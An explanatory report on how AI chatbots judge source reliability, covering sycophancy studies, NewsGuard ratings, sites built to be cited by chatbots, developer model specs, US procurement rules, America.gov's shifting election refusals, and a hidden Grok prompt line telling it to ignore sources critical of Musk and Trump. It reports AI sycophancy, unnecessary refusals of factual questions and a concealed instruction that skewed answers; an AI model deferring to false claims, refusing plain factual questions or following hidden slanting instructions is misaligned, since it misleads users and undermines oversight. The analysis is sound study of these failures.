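*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models on multiple-choice questions they had previously answered correctly. This time, the questions came with a source that backed a wrong answer and was described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. An expert or a textbook swayed them more than the user's own opinion did, and an answer from a lookup tool was among the strongest influences.

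This and the poor results on real outlets suggest that models use a source's record better when it is in the prompt than when they have to recall it.

A model can resist false claims and still judge sources poorly. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also followed credible sources only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. In half of those cases, the source was right and the model's first answer was wrong. Prompts that made the models less deferential to users also made them less willing to accept good corrections.

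The way researchers describe a source's record may matter as well. Turkish has one past-tense verb ending for events a speaker vouches for and another for hearsay. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how trustworthy a named source was. People changed their verb endings accordingly, but language models did so unreliably, and their choices depended on the prompt's format.

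In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) let models discover a failure for themselves in a survival game. Each of the four players knew the answer to one puzzle and could pay a coin to check a teammate's answer. Using a wrong answer could be fatal. One model played three of the players, and Chen scripted the fourth. When the scripted player was always right, four of the six models tested checked roughly 60 to 85% less than they did without memory of earlier games.

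After the scripted player failed once, in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its later checks at that player, up from 7% without any history. Claude Opus 4.6 checked more than it had with a reliable team, but spread the extra checks over everyone, including teammates who had made no mistakes. This is spillover, the loss of trust in a source's other claims, or in related sources, after one claim proves false. A model that does this might have doubted Noem's accurate photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong because the White House had altered its own copy.

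The timing of failures also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit after two failures in a row, but only 24% when the two failures were far apart. Chen ran each of these conditions only ten times per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

No published study appears to have measured how much less a model believes a source after learning that the source was caught falsifying evidence. Telling a model how often a source is right is a poor substitute, because a source that is right half the time might err at random, whereas a department that lies to protect its officers errs in a predictable direction and only on some subjects. Chen's scripted player gave wrong answers but had no motive to deceive. According to *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), repairing trust among people depends on the kind of violation and on how the violator responds. It is unknown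 whether models distinguish a mistake that a source corrected from a forgery that it defended.

An experiment could settle this by giving one of the invented agencies that Schuster and colleagues used a clean record, a promptly corrected error or a proven forgery, and measuring how far its influence changed. The researchers would need to ask about the subject of the forgery, an unrelated subject and a different agency in the same government, because a model that distrusted everything could pass a test limited to the subject of the forgery. They would also need to let the model report both accounts, which most of these experiments did not allow, and to include pictures and video, which none of them did. The invented agencies would have no political party, so swapping political labels would need a separate test.

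## News ratings, imitation news sites and state propaganda

Language models seem to use a source's record better when the prompt states it, so a developer could buy reliability ratings from a company such as NewsGuard and attach one to each page the assistant retrieves. NewsGuard is American, and its journalists have rated more than 36,000 news sources since 2018.

### How NewsGuard scores a site

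NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes nine pass-or-fail tests worth 100 points in total.

| Test | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish much false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors openly | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its owner and funding | 7.5 |
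| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers | 5 |

NewsGuard rates a site with 75 points or more as "generally credible" or better, and one below 60 as unreliable. An analyst reviews the site and asks it for comment if it may fail a test. Senior editors and the company's two chief executives then check the rating. NewsGuard aims to review every rating at least once a year.

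NewsGuard's total score combines accuracy with openness and newsroom habits. A site that published seriously false stories could fail the first two tests and still score 60, which NewsGuard calls "credible with exceptions". An accurate blog could score 57.5 if it hid its owner, editor and writers, mixed news with opinion and had issued no corrections in the past year. An assistant that ranked pages by total score would therefore place the false stories above the accurate blog. Using only the result of the first test would work better.

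On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its ratings had started to appear in ChatGPT and Gemini answers. The ratings come from NewsGuard's own browser extension, not from OpenAI or Google. The extension costs $4.95 a month and adds a score beside each source the chatbot cites. If ChatGPT cites TASS, Russia's state news agency, a subscriber sees a score of 15 out of 100. The score appears after the model has written its answer, so it can warn the reader but can't change how much the model relied on TASS.

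NewsGuard has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots choose sources badly. It earns money from subscriptions and from licensing its data to companies, including AI companies. In June NewsGuard (2026) also launched a rival chatbot, which costs $6 a month and answers only from about 12,000 sources that it rates as reliable. NewsGuard reported in its May announcement that leading chatbots repeat 28.79% of false claims, and in its June announcement that they repeat 35%. This commercial interest is a good reason to prefer tests that someone else grades, though it doesn't make NewsGuard's audits wrong.

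NewsGuard takes no fees from the publishers it rates, but its chatbot will share revenue with the publishers it cites. Some of them will also promote the chatbot to their readers in return for half of the resulting subscription fees. NewsGuard therefore has business partners among the outlets it rates. If a partner's score fell too far, the company would have to drop that partner's articles from the chatbot.

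### The charge of political bias

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard in late 2024 of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media, and said it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of the company's ratings, methods and communications, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its journalism.

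The FTC withdrew the demand in April because it had settled with three large advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars them from steering clients' money based on an outlet's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless a client explicitly asks. The FTC had already put a similar condition on the merger of two other advertising groups. NewsGuard said the settlement widened the retaliation by cutting the company off from customers. A judge refused to grant an early order against the FTC, and an appeals court heard NewsGuard's case in October, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

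NewsGuard replies that its tests are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low scores. The FTC's concern is partly valid even if the scores are fair. When a few agencies that control a lot of advertising all use one company's list, a single mistaken score can cost an outlet much of its income. Similarly, if ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all took their source weights from NewsGuard, they would all repeat its mistakes.

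The evidence that the scores lean left is thin. *Deception & Misdirection*, an article from the conservative think tank Capital Research Center, compares BuzzFeed's score of 100 with The Intercept's 80. BuzzFeed was the first to publish the Steele dossier, a set of largely unproven allegations about Donald Trump and Russia, while The Intercept published criticism of such reporting. The comparison is a reasonable challenge to BuzzFeed's score, but it is weak evidence of political bias because the same article describes The Intercept as left-leaning.

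Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub, an Austrian institute, found no bias against conservative outlets in NewsGuard's ratings. They explain that small, highly partisan sites tend to lack editorial practices and transparency, so they lose points. They also cite a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, in which NewsGuard's ratings largely agreed with those of other fact-checking efforts. That agreement makes it unlikely that the scores are arbitrary, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the raters share. A better test of bias would be to have analysts judge articles without knowing which outlet published them.

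### Imitation local news

Political groups run websites that look like local newspapers, and chatbots often cite them. NewsGuard asked seven chatbots election questions involving twelve such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, and Politico published the results in September. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, and that only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

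ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so smaller differences between them mean little. NewsGuard built its questions around sites it had already chosen, so chatbots probably cite such sites in fewer than 48.2% of their answers to ordinary election questions.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. This gap may reflect partisan tilt, meaning that a model treats sources differently because of their political side and not because of the evidence. It may also reflect volume. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so even a chatbot with no political preference would have cited them more. The audit cannot separate the two explanations without a count of the relevant articles each side had online.

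Two of the sites covered the same US Senate race in Alaska. American Independent Media owned The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, owned The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a real local outlet, identified both owners and had to explain that it was not connected to The Alaska Independent. An assistant that cited either site needed to name the owner, because "according to The Alaska Navigator" sounds like local reporting.

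In October, NPR found a newer network of sites posing as local news. NPR drafted 37 questions and put each one once to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers. Gemini never cited it but declined to answer seven times, and the network did not appear on Google's first page of results.

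NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, crediting him with the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 of the Beacon's stories were about McCann. After OpenAI responded to NPR's findings, NPR asked one of its questions five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time.

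The network's operators had made the sites easy for chatbots to read. They explicitly allowed many AI crawlers, wrote many articles as questions and answers, and gave every site a plain-text list of its articles. Many reputable newspapers block these crawlers, so a chatbot looking for news about a little-known candidate may find few other pages. NPR could not find out who ran the sites. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied involvement, and one of the candidates said she did not know who was responsible.

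A rating would probably not have flagged the Beacon in time. Somebody set up all 37 sites in the network on 15 September, about five weeks before NPR's test. NewsGuard says it quickly reviews new sites that attract attention with potentially false news. The Beacon might not have qualified, because its main fault was hiding whom it worked for, and McCann may really have had the most detailed plan. An assistant could still have noticed that the site was new, named no owner and wrote about only one politician.

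Conservatives have also influenced chatbots' election answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election guide run by one man. Copilot cited it in 75% of its answers about the election and ChatGPT in 22%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofit groups but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. A chatbot that cites the guide so often depends heavily on one person's choices about what to include, although the owner's politics do not show that the guide is wrong.

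Forum AI's test of four chatbots, the largest of these, had the worst result and is the hardest to interpret. According to Bloomberg Government, the company judged that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only about 36% contained a factual error, so most of the remaining failures presumably concerned bias or sources, which are more a matter of judgement. The 90% figure combines all three kinds of failure, so it does not show how many answers relied on a bad source.

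### Foreign propaganda

Under a special NewsGuard rule, a government-owned outlet can fail the first test if it repeats its owner's false claim without challenging it, even if it quotes the claim accurately. This is especially likely if no charter protects the outlet's independence. The rule does not mention the outlet's country, so it could apply to an American outlet as easily as a Russian one. But NewsGuard applies it only "in some cases", which leaves the company a lot of discretion.

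Chatbots already resist much foreign propaganda without a rating. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes an experiment with NewsGuard on 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the false premise.

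NPR counted an answer as a successful debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three quarters of the time on average. The AI summaries in search results did so less often, but still more than half the time. Google's summaries mostly succeeded, Microsoft Bing's mostly failed, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

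NPR compared AI with ordinary search by counting only complete failures. An AI answer failed if nothing in it challenged the false story, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story. Chatbots failed least often, followed by search engines and then AI summaries. This standard is lenient to both. A search engine could pass with one good link below several bad ones. Meta AI wrongly attributed one false story to a French magazine and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

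Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context and links. NewsGuard supplied the fact checks, but NPR judged the answers, so NewsGuard's commercial interest is less of a concern.

The experiment cannot show whether chatbots distrust these governments by default. Every story in it was false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored well, as it would have in many of Full Fact's tests. To find out whether chatbots judge a claim by the evidence or by the country it comes from, researchers would have to add true claims from the same governments and false ones from governments such as those of the United States and Ukraine.

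When asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media "rather than from publicly audited petition data". This was a good reason for doubt, because an interested party had supplied the figure and nobody had independently checked it. An assistant could apply the same reasoning to any government, including to DHS's figures on its own arrests. Doubting the figure only on the grounds that China lies would be much worse, because that reasoning would also lead an assistant to reject true statements.

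A country's institutions can still affect how reliable its officials are. Where a government controls the press and the courts, its officials are less likely to face consequences for lying, and fewer independent reporters can check what they say. An assistant should therefore look harder for outside confirmation of that government's claims. But an office's own record on the same subject is more direct evidence of its reliability than the country it belongs to.

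The distrust also seems to depend on the user's language. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The pattern also held for other countries with little media freedom. NPR asked its own questions only in English. An assistant may therefore doubt Beijing's account in English but accept more of it in Chinese. Neither China's record nor its form of government can justify that difference.

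Some failures may have more to do with what the search finds. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Claude may have trusted those sources too much or found little else to read. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In that situation, a low rating helps only if the model answers that it doesn't know, which the models in the SMeL Test rarely did.

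### Rating a government office

Ratings of news sites often don't cover official statements. The White House posted its altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong on X, which NewsGuard does not score because users can publish there with little vetting. Kristi Noem's false claim that Alex Pretti had brandished a gun reached many readers through news reports that quoted her. An outlet that quotes an official accurately can keep a high score, but that score is not evidence that the official was right.

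A high score beside a link also does not show whether the chatbot represented the page accurately. A Washington University in St. Louis study, cited by NPR, found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. If a chatbot repeated a newspaper's claim but dropped the words "police say", the reader would still see the newspaper's high score.

Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating organisation, does score government offices. Its *Government Sources* list, last updated in June 2026, rates the DHS website "low" for factual reporting, the White House and the Kremlin "mixed", the Bureau of Labor Statistics "high" and the Congressional Budget Office "very high". An assistant that used these ratings as weights would trust the Kremlin's website over the DHS's on every subject, even when the DHS was warning about a cyberattack.

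Media Bias Fact Check's *United States Department of Homeland Security* bases its low score partly on "documented inaccuracies" and selective presentation, which bear on whether to believe the department. But it also cites "extreme anti-immigrant policy", and an office can publish accurate figures about a harsh policy. An assistant that adopted the score would therefore trust the department less partly because of its politics.

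A single score for an office can also become outdated or too broad. Media Bias Fact Check's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)* now gives the US public health agency low credibility, although it describes the agency as historically trusted. A page on how measles spreads, unchanged for ten years, would get the same label as a page that officials rewrote last month.

Rating offices and subjects separately limits how much the score of one affects another. Media Bias/Fact Check rates the US immigration service "mixed", separately from DHS, its parent department. It also gives the White House's page on the origins of COVID-19 a lower score than the rest of the White House site.

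A rating of a site or page gives every claim in an official statement the same score. An assistant relying only on that score would have to give DHS's reason for a shooting the same weight as the street and time in the same announcement.

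## What developers and the US government tell models about official sources

AI companies give their models written rules, which could cover how to treat a single claim by an official, something a site rating doesn't do. Some of these rules are in long public documents that guide training. Others are in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A company can change a system prompt quickly because it doesn't have to retrain the model.

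Alex Pretti's death is a good test of such rules. Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Did Pretti brandish a gun?", and it retrieves Kristi Noem's statement that he did and a report on the videos that disprove it. The assistant should answer that he did not, and add that Noem said he did. A good rule would produce this answer without also making the model reject true official statements, such as the confirmation of Charlie Kirk's death.

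### Evidence against an official body

Anthropic gives the most direct rule. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it asks them to base their confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when these conflict with the position of an official scientific or government body. Claude should therefore rely on the videos rather than defer to Noem because of her rank.

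This rule's weakness is that it depends on how well the model judges evidence. A model that mistook outdated training data for evidence, as several chatbots may have done after Kirk's death, could use the rule to justify its error.

Under the constitution, Claude should also be even-handed, so that people across the political spectrum can see it as fair. It should usually keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, but state clear facts plainly and avoid false balance. Claude should therefore treat whether Pretti drew his gun as a question of fact, but set out the main views on whether the immigration crackdown in Minneapolis was justified, since that depends partly on values. A model might wrongly treat the question about the gun as one of values too, because Republicans and Democrats argue about it.

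OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, calls for "evidence-based information from reliable sources" on factual questions, with emphasis on the positions that have the strongest scientific support. The section on objectivity does not define "reliable" or mention government bodies. The emphasis on scientific support does not help establish what Pretti did with his hands, because there is no scientific literature on it. A model that treated every government department as reliable, as most of the models tested by Schuster and colleagues seemed to, could follow the rule and still repeat Noem's claim.

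On topics with several perspectives, the same section tells the model to give each view attention according to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict, as when many outlets repeat an official account that a single video contradicts. The section does not say which should count for more.

Other parts of the 2025 text are more useful here. OpenAI tells its models not to resort to "false neutrality" when there is no valid opposing perspective, which supports answering with a plain "no" once the videos are public. It also tells them to avoid subjective terms unless they are quoting or citing someone. Under that rule, ChatGPT could have reported that Stephen Miller called Pretti a "would-be assassin" without using the phrase as its own description. The rule also counts against the word "escalated" in the answer about Renee Good that Katie Miller complained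 about.

A separate rule on fairness requires models to apply the same standards in similar situations. In OpenAI's example, two students with different names who submit the same proof should get the same score. Under this rule, a model would have to doubt a Democratic governor's count of nursing-home deaths as much as a Republican secretary's account of a shooting if the evidence against each were equally strong. Developers and users cannot override the fairness rule, but they can override the default of objectivity. A company that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model could therefore tell it to argue the government's case.

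OpenAI also tells its models to give no authority to instructions found in web pages. If a DHS press release contained a hidden instruction for AI systems to call Pretti the attacker, ChatGPT should ignore that instruction. But this rule covers only instructions, so it doesn't help a model decide whether the press release's claims are true.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Deciding how far to trust a government department with a record of false statements could easily be one of those situations.

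Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. In the Pretti case, a model would have to state that the videos cannot show what the agents believed. But the value concerns the model's own honesty, so it doesn't settle whether to believe Noem.

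In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with essentially the same order of priority among instructions. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The objectivity section of the 2025 version had a similar problem. Its examples cover dog adoption, taxes on the wealthy and whether to misgender someone to prevent a nuclear war, but not a video that contradicts an official.

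Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. On official bodies, though, Anthropic has the more explicit rule.

xAI's instructions for Grok have focused more on the press. In May 2025 the system prompt warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, as Fortune (2025) reported. That wording covers Noem as well as the New York Times. In July xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". A careful reader would see that this covers a columnist's opinion of the agents but not a report that the gun was in its holster. A model that applied it more loosely might distrust the newspapers' analysis of the videos and have no matching reason to doubt DHS.

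The Decoder, a technology news site, describes another instruction, from 11 July 2025, that told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". This is good advice if it leads Grok to the original video, but poor advice if it leads to anonymous posts about the video. Grok's answers could change sharply within days during this period. On 8 July its answer was that the number of genders was potentially infinite, and by 11 July its answer was that this idea was "subjective fluff". On 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt.

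For controversial topics, Grok 4's prompt also called for a "distribution of sources representing all parties and stakeholders", according to The Decoder. This is a better search rule than anything in the objectivity section of OpenAI's 2025 text, because it would lead Grok to look for accounts from Pretti's family and the bystanders as well as from DHS. But Grok would still need a way to weigh what it found, because giving every party equal space could make the brandishing claim look unsettled after the videos had disproved it.

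### Federal rules for buying AI

US federal agencies may buy a language model only if it was developed in line with two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. President Trump set this requirement in an executive order of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, explains how to write the principles into contracts.

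Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Neutrality requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order's one example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the memo leaves out when it restates the principle.

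Neither text covers how a model should handle an official's claim. On the Pretti question, the duty to be truthful supports relying on the videos. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty could support a vaguer answer, but only if the model treats Noem's statement as "reliable information" that contradicts the videos.

A company selling to the government might prefer the vaguer answer because its customer belongs to the same administration as Noem. If the company refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the company the cost of removing the model. This pressure is concerning, but the rules do not require a model to agree with the administration. A vendor could fairly argue that truth-seeking requires contradicting a false official statement.

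As an exception to its neutrality principle, the order lets developers deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers if the user asked for them or if the judgements are "readily accessible to the end user". A company that told a model to favour official accounts might therefore satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the instruction. It would still breach the truth-seeking principle if the model then told people that Pretti had drawn his gun.

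The order lets vendors meet the disclosure requirement with a system prompt, specification, evaluation or similar document. In practice, agencies may be the only ones to see these documents. The memo requires agencies to request an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, guidance for users and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies can request further items, including system prompts, if they think they need them, with particular attention to how the model responds when information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation". That covers the Pretti question, but the memo doesn't specify the right instruction.

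The optional list also includes tests of a model on matched political questions, and features that make it cite its sources. Agencies can ask about changes a vendor made to comply with regulations from any government except the federal government. The list has no item for changes made at a federal official's request, although the system prompt might reveal some of them.

The memo suggests that agencies may want more documents for chatbots that serve the public, but does not require them to publish any. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In a May letter, the Department of Energy (2026) said agencies must enforce the two principles when they buy language models. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

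These rules work mainly through contracts with vendors, so they do little to stop an agency from adding its own instruction to a model it has bought. The order also states that it gives nobody a right to sue the government.

### America.gov and the 2020 election

On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a website where a chatbot answers questions about federal services from official sources. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. On the first day it contradicted Trump repeatedly. According to *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the chatbot answered that official federal sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome of the 2020 election. It also answered that the 22nd Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice and that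 Trump had already won twice.

America.gov gave these answers without relying on Trump's critics because federal agencies had already published evidence that contradicts him on elections, climate and prices. A chatbot limited to federal sources would have worked badly on the day Pretti died, when the federal account came from DHS and the best evidence against it came from bystanders. Such a chatbot could easily repeat a department's false statement about an event that has just happened, because there is no established federal record to check it against.

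Official sources can also disagree about simpler matters, such as a department's name. America.gov called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which Trump had ordered officials to rebrand as the Department of War. The budget office's memo uses the new name. An answer that gave both names would have avoided the disagreement.

While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot's answers began to change. It replied that it could not answer "political questions" when asked again about the 2020 election. It gave the same response when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

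The next morning, the chatbot's answers varied. At about 9:15, the Axios reporter Avery Lotz asked who had won in 2020, and the chatbot replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". A colleague in northwest Arkansas asked too and was told that Joe Biden had won. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that the wording of a question sometimes affected the answer as well. By the time Axios published the article that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers like the original ones again.

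The refusal made little sense, because the chatbot told Lotz in the same reply that it answered questions about official information. The federal government publishes the electoral vote count, so Biden's win is a matter of record, though whether he deserved to win is a political question.

In a brief statement, the White House said it would keep updating America.gov to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) dates the statement to launch day, when the CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale asked about the answers that contradicted Trump. The statement therefore came before the chatbot refused to answer the next morning and later started answering again, so it did not explain either change. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP story,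 said it was unclear whether anyone in the administration had changed the settings.

There are innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that if a question is close to a model's limit for political content, whether the model answers could be random. Gemini and Grok might also treat the question differently. America.gov may store some answers for up to two hours and reuse them, so one person could get an older answer while someone else gets a new one.

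Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a foundation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said the guardrails (the instructions and filters that limit a chatbot's answers) could also be shaping the output to suit the president or his party. The first refusals came during the launch event, which makes a deliberate change plausible. There is also evidence against one. On 30 September the chatbot still cited official price data to reject Trump's claim that the country had its worst inflation ever under Biden, and its original answers about the election returned the same day, so any effort to protect Trump from contradiction was narrow and short-lived.

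An operator can have good reasons to keep a government website out of politics. People who want help with Medicare don't need a chatbot's views on the president, and a service run by one administration could easily become its propaganda. Banning opinions would address that concern and still let the chatbot report election results. The question will matter more in early 2027, when the government plans to let people complete forms and applications through the site.

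### Grok and sources critical of Musk and Trump

In February 2025, xAI instructed Grok 3 to ignore some sources because of what they claimed. The instructions included the line "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Users found it when they asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quoted a Business Insider report that a setting displaying Grok's reasoning had revealed the line.

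The instruction was a bad way to handle sources because it told Grok to exclude them for their conclusions, however good their evidence. Excluding a site for publishing forgeries, by contrast, is a judgement about reliability that others can check. Taken literally, the instruction would exclude a court judgment that found Musk had spread a falsehood but keep an anonymous post that praised him. Grok would then find little criticism of Musk and might answer as if little existed.

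Grok still answered that Musk was a "notable contender" for the title. The answer may have come from its training, or the instruction may not have excluded every relevant page. A ban on sources can therefore distort an answer without fully controlling it, and this partial effect makes the distortion harder to notice.

Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, confirmed the change. He said an employee had added the line without asking for confirmation because they thought it would help. Fortune (2025) reported that he also said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin called the instruction "obviously not in line with our values". xAI removed it after users complained, according to The Decoder (2025). When Euronews (2025) checked, the instruction was gone and Grok named Musk outright.

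xAI's account may well be true, and the company admitted the change and reversed it quickly. But the employee's previous job is beside the point. The more serious problem was that one person could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner, and that users discovered it before management acted. It happened again in May, when another employee acted alone and added a line about "white genocide" in South Africa, which Grok then repeated in public.

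### Detecting a changed instruction

People cannot reliably discover such changes by asking the chatbot about its instructions. America.gov told Axios that it could not "share or reconstruct internal instructions". OpenAI's 2025 text lets a model refuse to confirm whether a confidential instruction exists, though the model should not lie about it. A model can also describe its instructions incorrectly.

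Publishing the system prompt is better. Anthropic keeps an archive of the prompts for its Claude chat service that goes back to July 2024. Willison (2026), a blog by the programmer Simon Willison, describes splitting this archive into dated files so that readers can see which lines changed between versions. A line about ignoring critics of Musk would be obvious there.

Anthropic and xAI both publish prompts for their chat products, so Willison's claim that Anthropic is the only major AI lab to do so seems too strong. xAI's public collection covers its Grok assistant and the Grok account on X, but it has had gaps. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on a line telling Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and Willison could not find that line in the published history. He suggested that xAI's system publish each prompt automatically when it goes into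 use, instead of relying on staff to do it.

Even a model's complete prompt may not show everything important about how it answers. In July 2025 users saw from the searches Grok 4 displayed that it looked for Musk's opinions before answering questions about abortion and immigration, although its prompt did not tell it to. An assistant answering a question about a disputed event should likewise show which pages it retrieved and which ones a rule excluded. Users could then tell whether the only video of a shooting was missing because the search had failed or because someone had blocked it.

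In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI commits to further transparency when it significantly changes its models' behaviour, for example through system messages. In March 2026 it described a commitment never to use such messages in products like ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity". Both commitments are useful, but the second covers only intentional compromises. The xAI employee reportedly thought the change would help, and a company could describe a similar mistake as unintentional. OpenAI encourages outside developers to be transparent but does not require it, so a government agency using an OpenAI model could keep its instructions secret.

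Companies have some good reasons to keep prompts secret. A published prompt can help people get around safeguards, such as those against building weapons, and a business may not want competitors to copy its work. Those reasons don't apply to rules about which news sources or political questions a chatbot must avoid, so an operator could publish those rules and withhold the rest.

A chatbot should also tell users when a rule has limited its answer. OpenAI's 2025 text gives an example where a developer tells the model to use only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles. The model should give the distance in kilometres and mention that it can't answer in miles, because leaving that out would mislead the user. By the same reasoning, Grok should have told users that its answer left out sources critical of Musk and Trump. America.gov told people it would not discuss election results,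 but it didn't tell them when that rule began or who wrote it.

A service like America.gov could label each answer with the time, the model that wrote it, the version of the instructions and whether it was a stored copy. Those details would have let Lotz and the colleague in Arkansas check whether their answers came from different models or different instructions.

Without that information, outsiders can still look for a change by asking the same question many times. If America.gov refused to say who won in 2020 in about 30 of every 100 attempts, hour after hour, chance could reasonably explain the conflicting answers. But if refusals rose from none to 90 in 100 within a few minutes, somebody had probably changed the instructions, the filters or the model. Outsiders would need the operator's dated records to find out who had done it and why.

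## How courts and Wikipedia lower their trust in a source

The developers' rules do not specify how much a model should lower its trust in an office that has made false statements, or when to restore that trust. US courts and Wikipedia's volunteer editors regularly face both questions, and they publish their reasons.

### The benefit of the doubt for officials

Courts start from a presumption of regularity, which means they assume that public officers have done their duties properly unless someone produces evidence that they have not. Judges ordinarily accept an agency's account of how it reached a decision, which documents it relied on and why it acted (Kranz, 2025, *When Government Gets It Right*). Without this rule, anyone challenging a decision could make the government prove every routine step behind it.

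In 1926 the Supreme Court held that courts presume officials have properly done their duties unless there is "clear evidence to the contrary." Gavoor and Platt (2021), in *A History, Taxonomy and Qualified Defense of the Presumption of Regularity*, found that courts now apply this presumption in at least 14 situations, with a different definition in each. They would keep it for routine official tasks, let a challenger defeat it by showing that an irregularity is more likely than not, and have courts examine motives more closely. An assistant could similarly trust DHS more on the date of an arrest than on an agent's reason for shooting.

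Some judges have stopped giving the Trump administration the presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials have acted properly. Andrew Mergen, who spent three decades at the Justice Department, sees an urgent need to protect the presumption, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for 'deference doctrine'* (2025). Gavoor and Platt oppose withdrawing it from a whole administration as a penalty, because nobody has said how the administration could earn it back. They would consider evidence of misconduct only in the case where it arises.

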